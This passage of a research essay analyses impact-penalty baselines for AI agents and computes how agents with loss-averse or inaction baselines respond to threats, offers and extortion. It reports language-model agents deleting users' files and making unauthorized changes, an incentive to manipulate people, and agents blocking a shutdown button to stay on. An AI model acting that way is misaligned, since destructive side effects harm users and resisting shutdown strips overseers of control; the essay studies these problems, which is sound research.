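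The same paper argues against the stepwise inaction baseline. An agent must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the baseline includes a broken vase and the agent has no reason to close the door. A two-sided penalty even discourages closing it, because saving the vase would depart from the baseline and be penalized too. Under the inaction baseline, the agent never opened the door and the vase is intact, so the agent closes the door to avoid a penalty.

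Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes the effect of its own earlier action. Designers want the agent to close the door, but they don't want it to put a rescued vase back on the belt. The inaction baseline encourages both actions, while the stepwise inaction baseline prevents both.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. If the agent gets a reward on every step on which the vase is safe, rather than once for rescuing it, it loses reward by putting the vase back in danger. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. Many tasks have no moment of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid shutdown. They conclude that the problem needs a new baseline.

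The stepwise inaction baseline has another problem when people respond to the agent. If the designer doesn't want the agent to be penalized for what people freely decide to do, the penalty has to ignore their reactions. According to a comment on the forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, this would give the agent a reason to manipulate people and bring about its effects through them.

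### Charging only for the final state

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, proposed a penalty whose total depends only on how the world differs from the baseline at the end. On each step, as Naiff and Goel write it, the agent pays

γ × (the new distance from the baseline) − (the old distance from the baseline).

This sum telescopes, so if the world starts at the baseline, the total after T steps is γᵀ times the final distance. The agent can move furniture to clean a floor and incur no total penalty if it puts the furniture back.

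The penalty has the same form as potential-based shaping, with the negative distance as the potential, but the designer deliberately keeps the term that remains at the end.

The formula implies that this penalty doesn't solve the problem of the rescued vase. In a world where the agent never acted, the vase is broken, so an agent compared with that world can still reduce its final distance by breaking the vase. If the run never ends and distances are bounded, the penalty has no more effect on the best policy than any other shaping term.

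### When doing nothing does harm

Two of the three baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible comparison. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot, which can stop in the middle of a room, but not for a car on a winding road. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that the car crashes if the agent stops steering. The stepwise inaction baseline therefore includes a crash at almost every moment, and the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

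Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent that takes over from a human driver on a highway. The car is already moving in the starting state, so the inaction baseline includes a crash too. Rollouts have a related problem because they assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. An agent about to jump has to evaluate the jump as though it would not try to land.

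A designer could use a safe default, such as staying in the lane, as the baseline instead of doing nothing. But choosing that default requires knowledge of the particular task, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say that the baseline should represent what happens by default and doesn't have to be safe or effective. If the default outcome is bad, the agent didn't cause it. This position is consistent, but the penalty still doesn't protect the coffee in the car.

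Sensitive environments cause the opposite problem, which gets worse as the agent's predictions improve. Small movements can change the weather months later, so an agent that predicts consequences well will expect almost any action to take the world far from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues conclude that it will either do nothing or, if the designer lowers β enough to let it act, have too little reason to avoid real damage.

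The obvious way to choose β, the weight on the penalty, is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer misses it, and the agent goes from doing nothing to doing harm. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious as the penalty grew and eventually stopped moving.

The deviation measure can also count the wrong things. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the agent's penalty depends on the mass of the waste. The agent would prefer a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of oxygen. To correct this, the designer has to specify which effects are bad, which most of these methods were meant to avoid.

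### Side effects in current AI agents

Language-model agents now cause the kind of side effect that Krakovna and colleagues anticipated in 2018 with their example of an agent that deletes files unnecessarily while removing a computer virus. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 incidents and exploits in which AI agents harmed users' files, and 39 percent involved deletion. In one case, an agent trying to fix a missing header file removed the entire set of programming tools.

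*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2 percent of all runs and 12.8 percent of runs in which the agent achieved the user's goal. Users may not look for damage when they see that the job is done. Ambiguous instructions made side effects more likely, but side effects still occurred in 8.4 percent of runs where the instructions were clear and the task contained a hidden trap. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies coding agents that complete the task but cause harmful side effects, which it calls "harmful success".

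The office test differs from all three baselines because it counts a change as a side effect if the user didn't authorize it. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, every file the agent moves is a change from the world in which it did nothing, but the user authorized those moves.

Impact penalties in their original form have mostly been used in gridworlds and games. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline for a reinforcement-learning agent and penalizes only negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times the rate at which an action does harm compared with a reference action. The designer can choose the reference action directly or take it from an existing policy, so the method need not assume that doing nothing is safe. In medicine, for instance, the reference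 for surgery could be a less invasive treatment.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Its method penalizes an action when a group of overseers scores it very differently from a cautious default, such as doing nothing, and adjusts the penalty's weight automatically as mistakes occur.

*RLVP* (2026) penalizes the agent during training for particular bad actions that a program can check for, such as running a destructive command, and uses no comparison world. The designer must list those actions in advance, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary. The agent may also still learn to do nothing, because when every attempt at a task fails, the penalty may be all it can learn from, and inaction is the easiest way to avoid it. The paper therefore advises designers to keep rewarding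 success at the task and never to penalize a lack of progress alone.

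## How would agents with different baselines answer a demand?

Researchers designed impact penalties to protect vases and files, but an agent with such a penalty would also apply it when threatened. The papers that introduced the penalties don't work out how the agent would respond, so the thresholds below are original calculations that apply the papers' formulas to the running example, where G is worth 10 and the harm −20.

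The calculations need four assumptions:

- The agent's reward is its state utility minus an impact penalty, and the penalty's weight β is 1.
- The agent pays the penalty once, on the final state.
- G and the harm are separate sources of value, so gaining one can't cancel a loss on the other.
- Chance works out the same way in the real world and the baseline world. If the threatener would punish a refusal in one, he would punish it in the other.

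### The starting-state baseline is loss aversion

A loss-only penalty on changes in the agent's own utility gives losses a weight of λ = 1 + β. With the starting-state baseline, G and the harm each count as a gain or a loss relative to what the agent had at the start. A designer who adds this penalty to prevent side effects also makes the agent loss averse. With β = 1, λ is 2, and the thresholds are the same as for the λ = 2 agent in the running example, 1/4 for the deterrent demand and 1/2 for the compellent one.

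### Why an inaction baseline makes the agent hold out

For a deterrent demand, doing nothing means leaving G alone, which is what the threatener wants. The inaction baseline is therefore a world with neither G nor the harm, the same as the starting-state baseline, so the threshold is again 1/4.

For a compellent demand, doing nothing means keeping G, which is a refusal, so the baseline already includes the threatened harm. An agent that refuses incurs no penalty even if it suffers the harm, because it is no worse off than if it had done nothing. Its expected value is 10 − 20p. If it gives in, it loses G, which it would have kept by doing nothing, and incurs a penalty of 10. It also escapes the harm, but a loss-only penalty does not count gains. Giving in is therefore worth −10, and refusing is better unless p = 1.

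At p = 0.9, for example, an agent with only state utilities compares 0 for giving in with −8 for refusing, and gives in. The agent with the penalty compares −10 with −8 and refuses. Both agents dislike the harm equally, but the penalty lowers the value of giving in for the second agent.

| Agent | p* for "do not take G" | p* for "give up G" |
|---|---|---|
| State utility, no penalty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
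| Loss-only penalty, starting-state baseline | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Loss-only penalty, either inaction baseline | 1/4 | 1 |
| Two-sided penalty, starting-state baseline | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two-sided penalty, either inaction baseline | 0 | Never gives in |

The stepwise inaction baseline gives the same answers as the ordinary inaction baseline here because the agent takes only one action. If the harm comes later, the answers match only with an inaction rollout. Without one, the agent would receive no penalty for a delayed harm, and the deterrent threshold would rise to 1/2.

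A two-sided penalty makes the agent easier to deter and harder to compel. If the agent takes G, the penalty of 10 cancels the gain of 10, so even a tiny chance of harm stops it. If it already holds G, giving it up incurs a penalty of 10 for losing G and an expected penalty of 20p for avoiding the harm. Giving in is therefore worth −10 − 20p, and refusing is worth 10 − 20p. Since both include the same 20p, the agent refuses however likely or severe the harm is.

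Under the loss-only penalty, the threshold would stay at 1 even without the assumption about luck. If chance worked out independently in the two worlds, the agent would sometimes suffer a harm that didn't occur in the baseline world. This would add an expected penalty of 20p(1 − p) for refusing, but refusing would still beat giving in by 20(1 − p)². Lindner and colleagues recommend exploring Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of particular histories. An agent that refuses by doing nothing produces exactly the baseline's probabilities, so it would incur no penalty under that method either.

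### Whoever sets the default steers the answer

Now suppose G is money in the agent's account, and a standing order will send it to the threatener at midnight unless the agent cancels it. The threatener says, "Let the transfer go through, or I will harm you." The agent still holds G, and the possible outcomes and their probabilities haven't changed. But doing nothing now means giving in, so the inaction baseline is a world without G and without the harm. Letting the transfer go through is worth 0, canceling it is worth 10 − 40p, and the threshold falls from 1 to 1/4.

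We can also reverse the deterrent demand. Suppose a courier will deliver G unless the agent turns the courier away, and the threatener demands that the agent do so. Doing nothing now means refusing the demand, and the threshold rises from 1/4 to 1.

| Situation (loss-only penalties) | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks G, and must act to get it | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Lacks G, and must act to avoid getting it | 1/4 | 1 |
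| Holds G, and must act to give it up | 1/2 | 1 |
| Holds G, and must act to keep it | 1/2 | 1/4 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent's answer depends on whether it holds G and not on the default. With the inaction baseline, the default matters and holding G does not. An agent with an inaction baseline therefore has a reference point but no endowment effect in the strict sense. It is more like the people who kept whichever insurance policy they were offered by default.

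A threatener who can arrange the default can exploit this. He can also seize G himself and then say "do not take it back". If the agent had done nothing, G would now be gone, so the inaction baseline no longer includes it. The agent lets him keep G when the chance of harm is above 1/4, although it would have resisted almost any threat if he had asked for G first. With the starting-state baseline, he would need a chance of harm above 1/2 whether he seized G or asked for it.

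Sometimes nobody has clearly set a default. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it is often not obvious how to choose the baseline policy, and left the question to future work. Suppose a program that automatically pays a company's bills receives an extortionate invoice. If "doing nothing" means being switched off, the bill goes unpaid and the program's threshold is 1. If it means continuing the usual routine, the program pays the bill and the threshold is 1/4. The designer may have chosen between these definitions for reasons unrelated to threats.

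### After the agent gives in

Suppose the agent has given up G under a compellent demand, the threat is over, and it now has a chance to get G back. How much is that worth to it?

With the starting-state baseline, the agent incurs a penalty of 10 for lacking G, which it had at the start. Getting G back adds 10 in utility and removes the penalty, so it is worth 20. The inaction baseline gives the same figure, because the agent would still have G if it had never acted.

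With the loss-only stepwise inaction baseline, getting G back is worth only 10. Doing nothing now would leave the agent without G, so being without G is the new baseline and incurs no further penalty. With a two-sided stepwise penalty, getting G back is worth nothing, because the penalty for changing the world cancels the gain.

This affects how easily the threatener can keep what he has won. Suppose he makes a second threat, "do not take it back", backed by a separate harm of −20 that wouldn't have occurred in the baseline world. The harm weighs 40 under all three baselines, so the threshold is 1/2 for the starting-state and inaction baselines but 1/4 for the loss-only stepwise baseline. Restarting the agent after the concession would also lower the threshold to 1/4 under the first two baselines, since its new starting state would not include G.

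An agent that takes back a concession is offsetting, because it undoes an effect of its own action. Lindner and colleagues propose that offsetting is desirable when it undoes something the agent did as a means to finishing its task, such as opening a door on the way to the store, but not when it undoes the consequences of the finished task. They suggest using a causal diagram of the task to tell the two apart.

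If the agent's task was to settle the dispute, handing over G was a means to that end, so the rule would, oddly, allow the agent to take G back once the dispute was settled. A designer who wants the agent to keep its agreements would have to specify that separately.

### Is it a threat or an offer?

The standing order shows how much depends on what counts as the default. The same problem arises in distinguishing extortion from trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the two have equivalent payoffs, since in both cases the parties bargain over an outcome that is better for each than the worst case. The essay separates them by comparing each with a default. Trade makes both parties better off than the default, while an extortionist threatens to make the target worse off than the default unless the target complies.

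The essay admits that "default" is vague. One possible definition is what a person would have done if they were only maximizing their own utility. Most people consider a law that punishes failing to help in an emergency legitimate, but under this definition it would count as extortion when applied to an egoist, who would otherwise have walked past.

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in defining coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on coercion classifies a proposal by comparing the outcome that the recipient would like less with a baseline. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat, and otherwise it is an offer. A robber who proposes to hurt a passerby unless she gives up her valuables is making a threat, because people normally keep their valuables without getting hurt. A travel agent who proposes to withhold a vacation unless the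 customer pays is making an offer, because people don't normally get free vacations. The article notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company.

We can put both proposals to the agents in the table. The robber demands G from a healthy agent and will otherwise injure it with probability p. The pharmacist offers a sick agent a cure in exchange for G, and without the cure the illness will persist with probability p. The injury and the illness are each worth −20. In both cases, an agent that gives up G ends up healthy, and an agent that refuses keeps G but ends up in poor health with probability p.

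| Agent | Pays the robber above | Pays the pharmacist above |
|---|---|---|
| State utility, no penalty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Loss-only, starting-state baseline | 1/2 | 1 |
| Loss-only, inaction baseline | 1 | 1 |

A designer would probably want an agent to refuse the robber and buy the medicine, but none of these agents does both. The agent with the inaction baseline is equally reluctant to pay the robber and the pharmacist, and at p = 0.9 it turns down a cure worth nearly twice its price. The agent with the starting-state baseline is more willing to pay the robber than the pharmacist, because it counts an injury as a loss but a recovery only as a gain.

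An inaction baseline leaves out the agent's own actions but keeps the other party's. To tell extortion from trade, we seem to need a world in which the other party made no proposal. Without the robber's proposal, the agent would be healthy and have G, whereas without the pharmacist's, it would have G but might still be sick. Under this no-proposal baseline, the robber's proposal counts as a threat. But with a loss-only penalty, the thresholds are again 1/2 for the robber and 1 for the pharmacist. Attributing the injury to the robber makes the agent count it as a loss, and so makes it more willing to pay him. A designer who wants the agent to refuse extortion needs to add a rule for responding to it.

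A no-proposal baseline removes the difference between deterrent and compellent demands. Without the threat, the agent would have ended up with G in both cases, either by taking it or by keeping it, so both thresholds are 1/2.

"What would normally happen" can also mean either what the recipient can predict or how people ought to be treated. The Encyclopedia describes a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969) in which a slave owner who regularly beats a slave offers to spare him one day's beating if he performs some task. This is an offer by the predictive baseline, because the slave would have been beaten anyway, but a threat by the moral one. Nozick proposed using the baseline that the recipient prefers when the two conflict. The slave would prefer the moral baseline, so the owner's proposal is a threat.

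The inaction baseline is predictive, so it includes any harm that someone would inflict if the agent did nothing, however wrong that harm may be. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer instead uses a moral baseline, judging a proposal by whether it would leave the recipient worse off than he or she ought to be. A designer could try to build this baseline into a penalty, but would have to specify what people and agents are entitled to.

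David Zimmerman suggests removing the other party's interference from the baseline. He imagines a destitute person on an island who is offered work for a pittance. If the employer is preventing anyone from building a boat, the offer is coercive, because the fair comparison is with a world in which the person could leave. In the standing order case, if the threatener set up the transfer, the baseline should leave it out. This would raise the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2 and remove the threatener's advantage. To apply this correction, the agent has to know who set the default, and the two sides may disagree about that. In 1962, the United States took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviet Union could point to the American missiles in Turkey.

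*Factors of extortion scenarios* also describes a difference between extortion and trade that doesn't depend on the default. Giving in to extortion encourages others to make threats, while striking a fair bargain encourages them to trade. So whether a payment is wise depends partly on how other people anticipate the agent's behavior, which the thresholds so far don't account for.

### If the threatener knows the agent's policy

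Suppose the threatener can read the agent's reward function and makes only demands that will work. If he can make the harm at most 40 percent likely, he won't threaten an agent without a penalty, but he can still deter an agent with either loss-only penalty. If he can make the harm 60 percent likely, he can get G from an agent without a penalty or with the starting-state baseline, but not from one with the inaction baseline. The inaction baseline therefore protects what the agent would keep by doing nothing, but makes it easier to stop the agent from getting anything new.

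He may also threaten a greater harm. For a harm H, the loss-only inaction agent's compellent threshold is 20/H, so with a harm of 40 he needs only a chance above 1/2. Against a two-sided inaction penalty, a larger harm doesn't help, because the harm cancels out. He would do better to change the default, because the agent then goes from never giving in to having a threshold of 0.

Anticipation can also change the baseline itself. If the threatener could tell in advance that an agent that never acts would never hand over G, he would have no reason to threaten it. The inaction baseline then becomes a world where the agent has G and nobody threatens it, so it no longer includes the harm. An agent that refuses and suffers the harm is now penalized for that harm, and the loss-only compellent threshold falls from 1 to 1/2. With the stepwise baseline, the threshold stays at 1, because the threat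 has already been made and doing nothing at this point means refusing.

It is not clear who benefits when each side can predict the other. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and finds no obvious solution. The target might commit to refusing, so that the threatener sees no point in making a threat, but the threatener might equally commit to carrying out the threat, so that the target gives in. The agent with a two-sided inaction penalty behaves as though it had committed to refusing, so if the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat, the agent suffers the harm every time.

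*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) studies a way to make failed threats less harmful. Suppose Alice wants Bob's AI agent to withdraw his business from a market, and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If she carries out that threat, Bob isn't hurt. Unlike a commitment never to give in, this doesn't make Alice worse off.

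For this to work, the agent has to respond identically to both threats, which an impact penalty could prevent. Suppose Bob gives burned money a utility of −20 but forgets to include it in a loss-only penalty with the starting-state baseline. The agent's compellent threshold is then 1/2 for the threat that hurts Bob and 1 for the harmless substitute, so Alice has a reason to make the threat that hurts him. To avoid this, Bob has to include the substitute in both the utility and the penalty.

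In preliminary experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some language models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. They were unsure whether this was a reasonable strategy. It also made surrogate goals trivial to implement, because a model that never gives in already responds to ordinary and surrogate threats in the same way. They therefore changed the instructions to get more varied behavior.

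### If the penalty is small

The value β = 1 makes the arithmetic simple, but designers could choose a much smaller weight. The general thresholds are as follows.

| Penalty | "Do not take G" | "Give up G" | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-only, starting state | 1/(2(1 + β)) | 1/2 | 0.45 and 0.50 |
| Loss-only, inaction | 1/(2(1 + β)) | (1 + β)/2 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Two-sided, inaction | (1 − β)/(2(1 + β)) | (1 + β)/(2(1 − β)) | 0.41 and 0.61 |

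For small β, the gap between the two thresholds is roughly β/2, β and 2β respectively. Compellence is still harder than deterrence at any positive weight, but at β = 0.1 a tester would need many trials to detect the difference. The extreme results need larger weights, with the compellent threshold reaching 1 at β = 1 for the loss-only inaction penalty and at β = 1/3 for the two-sided one. Such weights are not unusual, since Krakovna and colleagues tried weights up to 300 in their gridworlds.

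But a weight of 1 has a definite meaning here only because the penalty and the utility use the same units. Lindner and colleagues point out that, in general, the weight also has to convert the penalty's units into the reward's. For example, if the penalty counts states the agent can no longer reach, β = 1 could make it enormous or negligible compared with G. The weight may also change while the agent is in use. Overman and Bayati's method, for instance, continually recalibrates it to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. If the weight on a penalty like those above were set this way, someone who could provoke mistakes might raise it and make the agent easier to deter.

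### If the agent plans ahead

An agent that plans several steps ahead can consider giving up G now and trying to take it back later. Suppose the attempt would succeed half the time and the threatener wouldn't punish it. For an agent without a penalty, giving in is then worth 5 instead of 0, so its compellent threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The threshold also falls to 1/4 with the loss-only starting-state penalty, and from 1 to 1/2 with the loss-only inaction penalty.

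The stepwise baseline now gives a different result, because its penalty applies to each action separately. The agent receives a penalty of 10 when it hands over G, and recovering G later does not cancel it. Giving in is worth 5 − 10 = −5, so the threshold is 3/4. The rollout has the agent do nothing after the handover, so the penalty doesn't reflect its plan to take G back. Lindner and colleagues suggest rollouts could follow the agent's actual policy instead. The penalty for handing over G would then be 5, since the agent expects to recover it half the time, and the threshold would fall to 1/2, as with the ordinary inaction baseline.

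Planning can also make an agent more stubborn if it chooses its policy before anyone threatens it. Suppose the threatener recognizes half of all agents that would refuse and leaves them alone. A policy of refusing then carries only half the risk of harm. For an agent without a penalty, refusing is worth 10 − 10p, so the threshold doubles from 1/2 to 1. The same happens with the deterrent demand, so this agent refuses both demands until the harm is certain, even though it has no reference point.

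## Can an agent without a reference point still cling to what it has?

An agent without a reference point can still cling to what it has. It may do so because losing it would be ruinous, because moving it would use up resources, or because it may need it later. It may also refuse a demand to avoid inviting more, or because others respect possession. Inertia and caution about one's own values can also explain clinging without loss aversion, but both involve comparing options with the status quo, which then serves as a reference point. Each explanation predicts different behavior when a tester changes the situation, as with the wealth effects discussed earlier.

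### Ruin

An agent can't recover from some losses. A bankrupt trader can't keep trading to win the money back, and a robot with a dead battery can't drive to the charger. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied how the risk of such a loss affects an agent that treats gains and losses alike. The agent's state is a single number S, which we can think of as money. If S falls to zero or below, the agent is permanently ruined. On each step, it chooses between a safe action, which changes S by a fixed amount, and a gamble. Its reward is the change in S, so losing 10 counts as much as gaining 10.

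In the main example, the safe action adds 1. The gamble adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95, and ruin is worth −100. The agent gambles when it is far from ruin. Within 30 units of ruin, a single loss would ruin it, so it takes the safe action until it has built up a reserve.

The pattern reverses when every option loses on average. In another example, the safe action subtracts 16, while the gamble adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, for an average loss of 18. Within 16 units of ruin, the agent gambles because the safe action would ruin it at once. Chen solved the model for 495 settings. In 69 of them, every option lost on average, and in all 69 the agent gambled in the states nearest ruin.

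So the same agent avoids risk when things are improving and seeks it when they are getting worse, much like the people in prospect theory. Chen also calculated a loss-sensitivity ratio. If V(S) is the best expected return from state S, the ratio is

(the fall in V after a loss) / (the rise in V after a win).

In the main example, it settles at about 2.23 as the agent moves away from ruin, close to Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25.

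We can see where this number comes from by making wins and losses the same size. Far from ruin, V is slightly below what it would be if ruin were impossible. Call the difference the shortfall. Each win multiplies the shortfall by some number z below 1, and each loss divides it by z. Today's shortfall has to equal the discounted average of tomorrow's, so with win probability p,

γ × [pz + (1 − p)/z] = 1.

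For p = 0.65 and γ = 0.95, this becomes 0.6175z² − z + 0.3325 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is z ≈ 0.467. A win therefore removes about 53 percent of the shortfall, while a loss adds about 114 percent. The ratio is

(1/z − 1) / (1 − z) = 1/z ≈ 2.14.

A gamble with equally large wins and losses is therefore enough to produce a ratio above 2. In the main example, losses are 1.25 times as large as wins, which raises the ratio to 2.23.

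Even with a ratio of 2.14, the agent might accept a bet whose possible win is less than 2.14 times the possible loss, because V covers only the rewards after the current step. When the agent is far from ruin, a win or loss barely changes V, and the current reward matters much more. Suppose each win or loss is one unit, there is no safe action, and ruin is worth −4. The agent's return would be 6 if ruin were impossible, so the shortfall is 10 at ruin and shrinks by the factor z with each unit of distance from it.

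| Units from ruin | Ratio in V alone | Ratio including the current reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.14 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 2.14 | 1.00 |

Ten units away, the agent treats wins and losses almost exactly alike, though the ratio in V is still 2.14. Chen warns against reading the ratio as an estimate of the psychological λ. How close the ratio is to the human figure also depends on the odds. With even-sized gambles, it is 1.55 when the probability of winning is 0.55 and 4.34 when it is 0.80. Making ruin worse did not change the level at which the ratio settled.

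The agent doesn't need to know the odds to behave this way. Chen also trained an agent over 500,000 episodes by tabular Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Krakovna and colleagues used in their gridworlds. It learned to play safe near ruin in the growing example and to gamble there in the declining one. Its estimated values had correlations of 0.98 and 1.00, respectively, with the exact ones. Each episode started at a random distance from ruin, so the agent had plenty of experience near it.

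Chen leaves reference dependence, framing, probability weighting and the endowment effect out of the model, and doesn't claim to explain human behavior. The agent has no reference point in the sense used here, because V assigns each state one number, however the agent got there. In the main example, V bends 30 units from ruin, whereas in prospect theory the bend is at the reference point and moves with it.

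Ruin can still strongly affect how an agent answers a demand. Suppose ruin is worth −100 in the running example, where G is worth 10 and the harm −20. If G is the agent's only power supply, giving it up means ruin, while refusing is worth at least −10, so the agent refuses even if the harm is certain. If instead the harm would ruin the agent and losing G would not, refusing is worth 10 − 110p, and the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/11. In both cases, the agent would answer the same way if it didn't yet hold G and was told not to take it. For example, a robot whose battery will die tonight has as much reason to refuse an order not to take a power supply as another robot has to refuse an order to give up its only one.

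A careless test could mistake the effect of ruin for an endowment effect. Suppose a tester compares a robot told to give up its only power supply with a robot told not to take a second one. The first refuses under any threat, while the second, for which a spare is worth 10, gives in above 1/2. The difference looks like an enormous endowment effect, but the second robot will survive whatever it does. The tester should therefore also test the first robot with a spare. If it then gives in above 1/2, ruin explains its earlier refusal, whereas an agent with loss aversion would still count the lost power supply as a loss.

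A reward-maximizing agent doesn't always avoid a state it can't leave. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that heads straight for an inescapable end state because its rewards are zero there and negative everywhere else. Chen's agent avoids ruin because what it would lose is better than ruin.

### Switching costs and open options

As we saw earlier, if moving G takes effort worth 2, the agent's thresholds are 0.4 for "do not take G" and 0.6 for "give up G". *Costly switching from a status quo* (2018) develops a general theory of such agents. The utility lost by switching can depend on both the starting point and the destination, and the agent picks the option with the highest utility after subtracting that loss. This produces a bias toward the status quo and can make people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player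 does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If defecting would gain a player 2 but switching from cooperation would lose them 3, they keep cooperating.

A cost that depends on the starting point has the same mathematical form as a utility that depends on it, so we can't tell from the formula whether the agent has a reference point. If the agent still acts as though switching were costly after a tester has covered the cost, the remaining "cost" comes from a reference point.

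An irreversible move also removes the chance to decide later with better information. Suppose G is worth either 25 or −5, with equal probability. The average is 10, as before, but the agent will learn the true value tomorrow and can then discard G without penalty if it is −5. Holding G today is therefore worth (25 + 0)/2 = 12.5, and the threshold for giving it up permanently is 12.5/20, or about 0.63.

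Now suppose the threat lasts only one day. An agent that obeys "do not take G" may be able to take it tomorrow, while one that hands G over can't get it back. If the first agent has a 50% chance of still finding G available tomorrow, obeying is worth 6.25 and its threshold is only about 0.31. The second agent's threshold is about twice as high, even though neither agent has a reference point. To check for this effect, a tester can make handing G over as reversible as not taking it. If the second agent also has a 50% chance of getting G tomorrow, both thresholds are about 0.31.

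The value of open options doesn't always favor the status quo. An agent will give up a position with few options for one with more, whereas an agent attached to its position will hesitate.

For the same reason, we can't assume that every capable agent will resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that agents tend to avoid shutdown, roughly because it closes off so many possibilities. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can infer little about what a particular agent will do from what happens under most rearrangements of its values. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the related point that staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals but conflict with another, such as respecting people's preferences. We therefore have to work out what an option is worth to the particular agent, as in the sum above.

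### Incomplete preferences

The agents so far either preferred one of any two options or were indifferent between them, a property economists call completeness. Bewley dropped this assumption in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). His agent may be unable to compare two options, for example because it doesn't know the odds. He added an *inertia assumption*, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. According to *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000), the alternative has to be better under every probability distribution the agent considers possible. Inertia prevents the agent from making a series of contradictory choices.

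Suppose the agent estimates the chance of harm but thinks it could be off by 0.25 in either direction. If it holds G, it gives G up only if that is better even at the lowest probability in its range, so it complies with the compellent demand only when its estimate exceeds 0.75. If it lacks G, it takes G only if that is better even at the highest probability, so it defies the deterrent demand only when its estimate is below 0.25. The gap between these two thresholds is wider than the λ = 2 agent's.

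This agent weighs losses and gains equally, but it still has a reference point. It faces the same outcomes with the same probabilities under both demands, yet at an estimate of 0.5 it ends up with G if it started with G and without G if it didn't. The inertia assumption makes the status quo the default.

Other theories of rational choice include the status quo more explicitly. Masatlioglu and Ok's *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005) presents two models that allow for status quo bias and the endowment effect, with ordinary rational choice as a special case. Their *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2014) treats what a person starts with as a reference point that limits which options the person considers. That model implies status quo bias but not necessarily an endowment effect.

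*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom, so it won't trade in either direction. No utility function over toppings can represent this agent's preferences, but nobody can take its money through a cycle of trades. We can think of it as a committee in which every member has a veto. If one member cares only about pepperoni and another only about mushrooms, each blocks the swap that would hurt it, and the committee keeps what it has.

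The veto works only if the agent already has a pizza to keep. A reader of *Why Subagents?* asked what the agent would choose if it had neither pizza, and how close it has to get to the mushroom pizza before it counts as having it. Wentworth replied that the first choice depends on how the system works inside and isn't determined by the preferences.

An agent could also choose at random when it can't compare two options. In the example with uncertain odds, it would give in half the time at any estimate between 0.25 and 0.75, whether or not it held G. So incomplete preferences alone don't make an agent cling to the status quo.

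The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to use this to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he proposes training an agent to have no preference between any two courses of events in which it shuts down at different times, and to choose between them at random. Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or block it. If it leaves the button alone, it gets a reward of 1 immediately and has a 10 percent chance of staying on long enough to get 2 more. If it blocks the button, it gives up the immediate reward but has a 90 percent chance of getting the later one. An ordinary maximizer blocks the button because its expected total is 1.8 if it does and 1.2 if it doesn't.

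Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each shutdown time. If it shuts down early, it earns 1 by leaving the button alone and 0 by blocking it. If it shuts down late, it earns 3 by leaving the button alone and 2 by blocking it. Leaving the button alone is better in both cases, so the agent does that. The ordinary maximizer defends its current operation despite having no reference point, while Thornley's agent doesn't, even though its preferences are incomplete. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

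A capable agent may not keep its preferences incomplete. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retract the claim that there is nothing wrong with the pizza agent. They imagine a committee of two who both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about anchovy. One vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and the other vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee can get stuck with mushroom. Both can expect to do better if they agree in advance to give up some vetoes at random, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before and pepperoni more often. An agent that can bind itself like this has a reason to complete its preferences, which would also remove its attachment to the status quo. The argument assumes that the members have the same beliefs about which trades they will be offered.

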